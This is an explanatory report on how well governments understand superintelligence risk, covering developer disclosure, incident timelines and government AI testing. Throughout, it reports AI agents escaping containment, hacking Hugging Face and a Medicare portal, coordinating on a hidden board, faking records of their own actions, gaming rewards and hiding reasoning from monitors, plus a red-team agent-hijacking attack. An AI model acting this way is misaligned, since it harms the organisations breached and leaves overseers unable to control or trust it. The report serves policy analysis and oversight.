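# Are governments well enough informed about the risks of superintelligent AI, and does industry lobbying shape what they learn?

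## What does it mean for a government to be informed about superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. There is no agreed example yet, but several companies are trying to build one. Since 2023, heads of government, legislators and company executives have argued in public over whether people could control it. A recurring complaint is that governments know too little about the danger, and that the AI industry's lobbying (paid efforts to influence officials directly) helps keep them uninformed.

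Part of the complaint predates the alarm of 2026. Helen Toner, then director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that AI was discussed differently inside the leading AI companies than outside them (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). The heads of those companies also warn in public. On 30 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, urged US lawmakers to give the government the power to halt AI development temporarily. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes. Such statements are evidence against the view that the industry hides the danger, but they do not disprove it, because an executive can warn about AI in general while the company keeps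 particular test results to itself.

### The terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI before he resigned and now leads a small research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, adds in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) that it would also be faster and cheaper than people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, roughly human-level performance over a wide range of tasks. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* notes that researchers have not agreed on a threshold for either. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, told NDTV that present abilities are "spiky".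 He thinks AI is already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but still short on common sense. Allen (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported on 24 November that even the companies' unreleased models did not yet far surpass humans in virtually every field.

The American government's use of "super intelligence" can mislead because, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, President Trump prefers the term as a name for AI of any kind. The White House has a Super Intelligence Force, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither name is evidence that anyone in the government thinks superintelligence is near.

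A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In 2026, these companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A technical assessment is evidence on what a model can do and how it may fail, such as test results, incident reports and forecasts with stated methods. The most discussed example of 2026 concerns AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside research groups, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports their finding that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files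 on an unauthorised board, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had successfully faked records of their own actions, on what the reviewers called a small scale. By contrast, when Beall (2025) told a House committee that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", he was making a judgement about policy, from which an official could not learn what any particular model can do.

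### One complaint, four claims

The complaint runs together four claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for the next.

An *access gap* exists when officials cannot obtain a technical assessment that exists. For example, an analyst at a government testing centre might read in a newspaper that a developer's engineers are using an unreleased model inside the company, a practice known as internal deployment. If she asks for the model's test results, no law obliges the company to share the results it has, and it might instead send her the system card (the document in which a developer reports its own tests at release) for the previous model.

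An *understanding gap* exists when officials can obtain the assessment but have not read it or cannot interpret it. For example, a 200-page system card might be on a developer's website for a month before a senator's aide who covers banking, transport and technology reads the summary, the night before a hearing. He sees that the model did badly on a test of dangerous skills and is reassured. He misses the note that the developer ran the test with safeguards on, so the result shows little about what someone who stole the model could do with the safeguards off.

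In an *action gap*, officials understand the assessment but do not act on it, for good or bad reasons. Suppose a minister goes through the same card with a competent adviser and understands all of it, but decides against a new law because she expects it to drive developers abroad. She may be wrong, but another briefing on the model would not change her mind.

The remaining claim is that industry money widens one of these gaps. Testing it means asking what would have happened without the money. Would the analyst have had a legal right to the results if the company's lobbyists had not opposed that right? Would the aide have read the card differently if a trade association had not supplied his only briefing? The minister's case is different because, if political donations explain her decision, money has shifted policy towards the industry's interest (regulatory capture) without changing what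 she knows. That would be serious, but it would not show that lobbying keeps governments ignorant.

Real cases can combine these problems. On 15 September 2026, ten members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to their leaders asking for AI legislation. They cited the METR and Redwood figures, so they had seen and understood that one document. But FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that they also said Congress could not rely on the companies' "self-selected public reporting", which is a complaint about access. The House was also about to recess until after the midterm elections, which is a matter of action. President Trump had called the fears a "hoax". He had also argued that the government already has enough authority over AI companies and that restrictions could benefit China. A person could hold those last two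 opinions while accepting every finding in the review.

According to the letter, OpenAI itself did not know for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. This fits none of the gaps. OpenAI could not have withheld an assessment that nobody had made, and lobbying of officials is a poor explanation for ignorance that the company shared with the government.

### Tests of adequacy

What would count as informed enough? Four questions can be put to any government without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

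*Can officials get the evidence?* Kokotajlo told senators that OpenAI let METR investigate only one of several incidents and gave it six days on the premises. METR is a private body, but legislators were relying on its work, so the limits on its access also limited what they could learn. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that a June 2026 executive order was meant to give the federal government more visibility into models before release. Dave Kasten, a policy specialist quoted in Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, called the order's 30-day review period a "reasonable compromise" but thought a bigger question was how much the government learns about what goes on inside the companies. A review before release does little when the developer is already using the model internally.

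To be well informed, a government must be able to check what developers tell it. An official who sees only a developer's own test results depends on the developer's choice of what to test and what to publish. Checking requires either direct access to the model, which testing agencies such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are meant to provide, or an outside evaluator whose access the company does not control.

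*Do they understand it?* A fair test is whether the official can say what the result leaves open and what further result would change her mind. She could agree with the document, or be alarmed by it, without understanding it. A reader who took the 7% figure to mean that the agents faked 7% of everything they did would fail the test.

Information has to reach a government in time for the decision at hand. The agents attacked in July, the review appeared on 26 August, the House members wrote in mid-September, and the House then recessed. These intervals may shrink. Amodei wants Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones, which would give outsiders time to at least examine them. Without such a pause, even an accurate report could describe a model that its developer has already used to build the next one.

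A government that accepts a briefing without checking it fails these tests just as badly whether the briefing is alarming or reassuring. A government that checks the evidence carefully can pass all four and still conclude that superintelligence is decades away.

### Why being informed cannot mean agreeing

A government can be informed about superintelligence without being alarmed by it. Some who say governments are poorly informed seem to assume otherwise, but their standard would make every doubtful official ignorant by definition. It would also require a settled expert view for officials to share, and there is none.

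Some forecasts suggest that very advanced AI could be only a few years away. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI companies automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Turner told NDTV that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought it might arrive as soon as the following year. AI company leaders had made similar forecasts earlier. CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* told legislators that Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated AGI was three to five years off.

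Others expect a much longer wait. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades", and Brookings thought this was probably the best summary of the prospects.

"By the end of 2028" and "maybe decades" are forecasts of different things. Kokotajlo's date is for automating one kind of work, research, while LeCun was talking about general intelligence, roughly human-level performance over a wide range of tasks. A forecast can also carry a condition that readers miss. Suppose an expert thinks it 80% likely that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, gives even odds that it comes by 2050. Her headline date is 2050, but she gives AGI only a 40% chance by then (half of 80%). She could also accept Kokotajlo's guess about automated research without contradicting herself.

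The central question is what happens once AI research is automated. On one view, AI systems would then improve AI systems at a growing pace and soon far surpass people, a process called recursive self-improvement. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, is more doubtful. He cites AI's uneven performance and the enormous inertia of the real world, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a Guardian report of January 2026.

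Forecasts also change. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in late 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that by the end of that year the group had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034 and for autonomous coding to the 2030s. Nine months later, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research, which is harder to automate than coding, would be automated by the end of 2028. The group deserves credit for changing its forecast on new evidence, but a government that judged how well informed it was by whether it agreed with the group would have had to move its own date later and then earlier again.

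O'Shaughnessy (2023) made the sceptics' case about what officials should believe in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. He argued that nobody can conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, so officials must infer, as they do when they judge whether China will invade Taiwan. But he thought they were far worse equipped to weigh claims about AI, and that the press and investors reward hype. He wanted leaders to ask whether the worry was diverting resources from present harms, justifying costly policies, or excluding civil-society groups from policy discussions. He also described lobbying in the opposite direction from the one now alleged. The White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then existing. He wrote that this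 mirrored lobbying by companies like OpenAI and largely spared the products they were already selling.

Some of the sceptics' evidence is now out of date. In July 2025 Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a technician's level, but by September 2026 Kokotajlo was telling senators that AI systems write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Brookings also cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence, but that survey dates from March 2025 and covered whether one method would work, not when general intelligence might arrive. Tech Policy Press' *What happens when superintelligence doesn't appear in a few months* still describes language models as "bad at math", which is hard to reconcile with Turner's account of OpenAI models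 solving problems that had gone unsolved for decades. Its argument that people keep treating superintelligence as almost imminent, and that it is unclear what missed deadline would count against them, has held up better. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* also criticises the security scenarios in circulation, calling one a "speculative smorgasbord".

More facts do not always produce agreement. Some observers took the Hugging Face attack as a grave warning, while others, Fortune (2026) noted, took it as a marketing stunt. Some of the doubters in government already knew the argument. Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovene version of an MIT Technology Review article, that the White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan had heard the predictions and judged them wrong. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.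 Both men had been technology investors, which is a reason to examine their interests but does not show that they lacked information.

### Which officials?

"The government" is several groups of people, and one may hold what another lacks.

Legislators often hear general warnings. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported, with some surprise, that House members themselves raised AGI and superintelligence at the hearing where Beall testified. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private bipartisan briefing with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark and with Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026) announced the briefing in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, and Solender (2026) described the mood that week in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Legislators' staff need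 to be considered separately, because a member with several committees mostly reads what an aide has picked out, and a senator may have attended Hinton's briefing even though nobody in the office has opened a system card.

Ministers and the White House have more direct access to the companies. O'Shaughnessy recalled that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, spoke of the threat of "superintelligent" AI in 2023 after meeting AI company heads. The White House also holds documents that others do not. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Its cyber office later declined to give key documents on the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing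 Framework* reports. Having documents does not guarantee that officials can interpret them. When Trump replaced his national cyber director that November, a person familiar with the change told reporters that the outgoing director lacked the credentials for the job.

Technical agencies employ the people best able to understand an assessment, but what they learn may not reach others. CAISSI stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened there in deference to the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the task force does not include CISA, the federal cybersecurity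 agency, even though CISA is the agency that works with the operators of critical infrastructure.

An access gap can therefore open inside a government when a public office, rather than a company, withholds information. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the task force's chair in October asking for a national AI safety and cyberdefence strategy. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that they wrote to him again in mid-November.

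## What do AI developers know that governments do not?

A company that trains a model runs the first tests on it, decides who may use it and keeps the logs of what the model did. A government gets what the company publishes or volunteers, what the law requires it to disclose, and what leaks. American federal law requires little disclosure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column from April, said the law required "zero transparency" and claimed that AI companies were becoming less open as their models became more powerful. The claim about openness now looks weaker than the one about the law, since companies published some of the year's most revealing documents after April, though often because something had gone wrong.

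### What outsiders cannot see by default

Outsiders sometimes do not know that a model exists. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the model in March 2026 only after an accidental data leak had revealed it. Anthropic held the model, Mythos, back from general release in April because of the hacking risk. Some officials may have heard about it before the public did, but *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) does not make clear which ones. An official would not say whether Anthropic had briefed the Pentagon, with which it had been feuding for months. Spokespeople for the Commerce Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA did not immediately respond, which does not show that the agencies were unaware of the model.

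In August Anthropic described "Model 2", an unreleased model that it had no plans to offer to customers. The US government had introduced a voluntary review early that month, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, but the review covers models before release and so might never have reached Model 2. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Officials could learn this much because Anthropic published it in a risk report. In the same report, the company raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment (models acting in ways their developers did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model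 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what its models could do, a problem that officials would still have had with full access to the test results.

Less is public about training runs. On 22 November OpenAI released figures on its progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. The figures appeared in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Altman called them "a lot of transparency", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). OpenAI chose which figures to release and when. When a company publishes nothing, even former insiders have to rely on estimates. Kokotajlo, citing "recent estimates", told senators that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on AI research and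 development.

Executives also talk to officials privately. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said in July he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with the White House. Such a conversation does not give officials evidence they can check.

The same is true of some public remarks about unpublished tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman told a newsletter writer in August that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Readers learn from this that there is a problem, but not which models have it or how often it appears. OpenAI had been much more forthcoming in July, when it published a description of an internal model that had misbehaved badly enough for the company to take it offline. The newsletter writer Zvi called the description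 "candid" and noted that OpenAI had kept it off its official account for fear of seeming to promote itself. If that was the reason, the common suspicion that AI warnings are marketing led a company to publicise a real test result less widely.

Near misses are even harder for outsiders to see, because often nobody outside the company has noticed any damage. When Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September, he relied on a remark in Time magazine by an anonymous OpenAI employee, who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". He asked Altman to describe every case in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation.

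### Staff dissent, and the Axios report of November

Some disagreement inside the companies reaches Washington openly. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. By September, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 signatories to what appears to be the same letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the petition is poor evidence of what employees would say against their employer's wishes. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports a claim by Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. If they are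 right, officials who know the companies' views only from interviews underestimate how worried those executives and researchers are.

On 24 November Axios published a more specific account, based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It reported that many employees thought some unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* summarises the employees' two main concerns. One was reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests and can teach it to game the reward. The other was that the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or gave explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Freedom Bunker adds that staff had found some models difficult "if not impossible" to contain or control in internal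 tests.

The sources disagreed on a remedy. Some thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Several employees also said that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. If they are right, some employees understand the risks better than their executives do, which limits what a government can learn from meeting a chief executive.

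The Axios report draws on two dozen sources at two companies, which is a lot for a story of this kind, and neither company's reply reads like a denial. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". But IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that Axios did not name the employees who feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. Inc. Russia makes the more basic objection that nobody outside the companies can judge the scale of the threat while the models' characteristics remain secret. Allen also cautioned that even the unreleased models fell short of superintelligence.

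Lawmakers responded to the article much as other readers did. IBTimes UK quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the public to "hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. They might have learned more from a classified briefing. Senator Chuck Schumer had demanded one for all senators in September, on topics including the testing of frontier models.

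### The Medicare breach

Dates are available for when the developer and officials each learned of some of the 2026 incidents. Australia's record is the fullest, because in November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about an OpenAI agent that had reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and, for June, also from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

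| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent reaches the non-public data during a test |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
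| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's senior advisers get a briefing |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |

The delay had several causes. For almost eight weeks, OpenAI could not report the breach because it had not identified it. It then knew about the breach for at least 29 days without telling the Australian government, which is a clear example of an access gap. The last nine days of the delay occurred within the government. On 19 September, someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, and the agency's security chief said it had not.

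OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*, citing BBC coverage, reports his explanation that staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and looked for their technical counterparts. This plausibly explains why OpenAI emailed a public inbox, but it explains less well why the company waited a month to do so. Kwon also said OpenAI would now report incidents before it fully understood them, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. He supported a legal duty to report, the opposite of what one would expect from a company lobbying to keep such incidents quiet.

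The officials also wanted some control over what became public. On 18 September, the security chief, worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, wrote that he would ask the company to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach the following week.

### Hugging Face and the incidents that followed

OpenAI took roughly a week to learn of the Hugging Face attack, but it already had signs that its test environment was failing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes two, both from the company's technical report. An internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, such signals "could have triggered an earlier response".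 So while neither OpenAI nor governments knew of the attack at first in July, OpenAI had known for weeks that models were getting out.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and on 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had hacked it. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) reports that OpenAI realised the agent was its own only after this announcement, and that the FBI had heard about the hack before OpenAI noticed it. The two companies first spoke about it on or around 20 July. OpenAI told the reporters that their story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were. In a post on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Both accounts could be true, since the post gives no date for the discovery.

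The White House learned of the incident more directly than Congress, and possibly sooner. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* cites a White House official as saying that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had received a briefing by 23 July. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited OpenAI's public post and press coverage when they wrote to Altman on 31 July. The agents' secret message board became public on 5 August, in a talk at a security conference. The full reports, 37 pages from OpenAI and 91 from METR and Redwood, followed on 26 August.

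Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The signs from May and June were therefore outside their remit, and officials have mainly OpenAI's account of them.

Another episode became public on 4 September, when outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their reconstruction of roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German software wiki. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Blumenthal's letter notes that the researchers believed OpenAI had known by June. If they are right, OpenAI withheld the episode for more than two months, including the weeks in which it was publishing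 updates on the Hugging Face attack. This is stronger evidence of withholding than the attack itself, although the June date is the researchers' inference.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and with Census Bureau data, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that the incidents dated from the summer and that OpenAI had told the agencies only in the weeks before the disclosure. OpenAI said that none of the incidents was a breach. The SEC said that it knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information, and the Commerce Department said that the Census data was public.

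Transluce, an outside research lab, had found more activity and reported the same day that an agent apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Transluce had found traces of the agents' activity on the open web and taken them to OpenAI, so in this case an outsider informed the developer. It also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and several state governments, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

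Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that by then OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations and expected its review to take months. They add that agents had done these things largely without their developers "knowing in real time". Altman admitted that the company had not moved as fast as it would have liked and said it was dealing with the most severe cases first. Some of the delay therefore comes from the work of searching enormous logs. But only OpenAI can search them, and it decides which agency hears first by its own ranking of severity.

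Anthropic also had incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest breach therefore happened at most about four months before the disclosure, but these dates do not show when Anthropic learned of the breaches. In October Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at Anthropic, told the Australian inquiry that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none, TVN24 reported. The search counts in Anthropic's favour, but the legislators could not repeat it because Anthropic holds the records.

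### Who inside a company may speak

Employees can tell officials what their company has left out, unless they have promised not to or fear the consequences. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company for life. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI removed the terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them. Such agreements are broader than a duty to protect trade secrets because they can cover criticism that reveals nothing confidential. Kokotajlo told senators that he had left OpenAI partly to speak more freely.

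Employees also fear dismissal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, warned its leaders that the company was doing too little to stop foreign actors from stealing its technology. He says that OpenAI fired him for speaking up, which OpenAI denies. His warning followed an intrusion by a hacker, which executives described to staff and the board in April 2023 but did not make public. According to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), they did not tell the FBI either, because they judged that the hacker had no links to a foreign government and that national security was not at risk. They may have been right, but the FBI had no chance to judge for itself. People familiar with the matter revealed the intrusion more than a year later.

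Staff have spoken more openly in 2026. Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic while publicly endorsing Coxon's warning, and Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher, wrote publicly that he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage closely with the models' explanations. But these are opinions and personal observations, and the people who told Axios how particular unreleased models behaved spoke anonymously. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help a rival or a criminal, but that is a reason to give the account to a government in private rather than withhold it.

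### How much is already public

Governments can learn a lot about AI risks from what the companies publish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published the conclusions of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had advised against deploying an early version. Few industries publish that kind of advice about their own products. BNN Bloomberg's *New AI model left hidden notes for itself* (2025) reports that Apollo had seen the early version try to undermine its developers' intentions, but thought the attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Anthropic said it had added safeguards before release.

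Blumenthal's letter is evidence that such publications reach legislators. He complained that GPT-6 Astra was "less monitorable" than its predecessors, which OpenAI had disclosed at the model's launch, and he cited the METR and Redwood review in a footnote. In the summer of 2026, a Senate office could learn a good deal by reading public documents, but more disclosure would not have helped an office that did not read them.

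System cards leave a lot out, however. They describe models that a developer is releasing, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Next Web points out that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents might not cover the attack for a similar reason. A developer can include an embarrassing result in a system card, as Anthropic did with Apollo's advice, but readers cannot tell from the card which results the developer omitted. Companies can also publish on internal models, as Anthropic did in its risk report on Model 2.

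Outside evaluators write their own conclusions, but the developer can decide what they see. Blumenthal, relying on The New York Times, said that OpenAI dictated the terms of the METR and Redwood review and limited access beyond the single week of data. In a later letter to OpenAI, Casar objected that supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. He added that the investigators themselves could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Because access was limited, officials cannot tell from the review whether the week in question was typical. None of this shows that the review was wrong, and its findings were unflattering to OpenAI.

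The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a shared briefing for governments. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and a panel of government nominees advises them. The experts have the final say over the content, so no developer can edit out an unwelcome finding. But they mostly synthesise published evidence, so a result that a company keeps private is unlikely to appear. The report also came out in February, before any of the incidents described here.

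## Can governments test advanced AI for themselves?

Several governments now employ people to test AI models directly, so they do not have to depend on what developers publish. In the United States, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this work. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The European Commission has its AI Office, which enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. American and British testers normally see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, while the Commission has had legal powers to demand access since 2 August 2026.

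### How a test works

The American and British governments test advanced AI under agreements that developers are not legally required to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American ones in August 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that these gave the institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to major new models before and after release. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and said it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

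The developer then supplies a model, and the version it chooses limits what testers can learn. To measure the model's underlying abilities, testers need a version without safeguards. They may also want early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) or the raw chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers).

Developers do sometimes supply these things. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. It listed the US and UK institutes among the assessors it worked with. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported receiving the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought.

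The two sides also have to agree on timing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. An agency that receives a model a week before launch can run the tests it has ready, but it will struggle to design a new one if the model does something strange.

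In some tests, staff give the model tasks and score the results. In others, called red-teaming, they attack the system to find weaknesses. In July 2025, CAISSI (then CAISI) red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped the centre's staff understand how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and this attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites.

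OpenAI had an interest in presenting this cooperation favorably, but it credits government staff with finding flaws that were new to the company. A good testing agency can therefore discover things the developer does not know.

Agents are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so someone has to examine every step. Testing can also go wrong. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. In some cyber evaluations, testers deliberately lower the safeguards, so an agency running them needs secure computers as well as skilled staff.

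Finally, testers may again need the developer's consent, this time to publish their report. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before it appeared, a condition METR stated at the top of the post. A government agency's own superiors can also forbid it to publish.

The table marks where the developer's consent comes in. Its last column summarises the Commission's powers under the AI Act.

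| Step | Voluntary test in the US or Britain | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer must agree | The Commission can demand documents and access, and can fine a company that refuses |
| Version | The developer must agree to supply an unreleased model or one without safeguards | The Commission can request access by technical means, including to source code |
| Time | The developer and the agency negotiate | The Commission sets a deadline for access |
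| Tests | The agency chooses, within the agreed access | The AI Office or experts it appoints choose |
| Report and readers | The agreement may let the developer approve or redact what the public sees | The developer has no veto, but the Commission must protect trade secrets |

A government can do some testing without the developer's cooperation. It can buy access to a released model as any customer would, or download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. But this testing cannot begin before the model's public release, and customers of closed models do not normally receive a version without safeguards.

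### Three agencies compared

AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Models have improved, but FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the US centre received the same sum in each of the three fiscal years to 2026.

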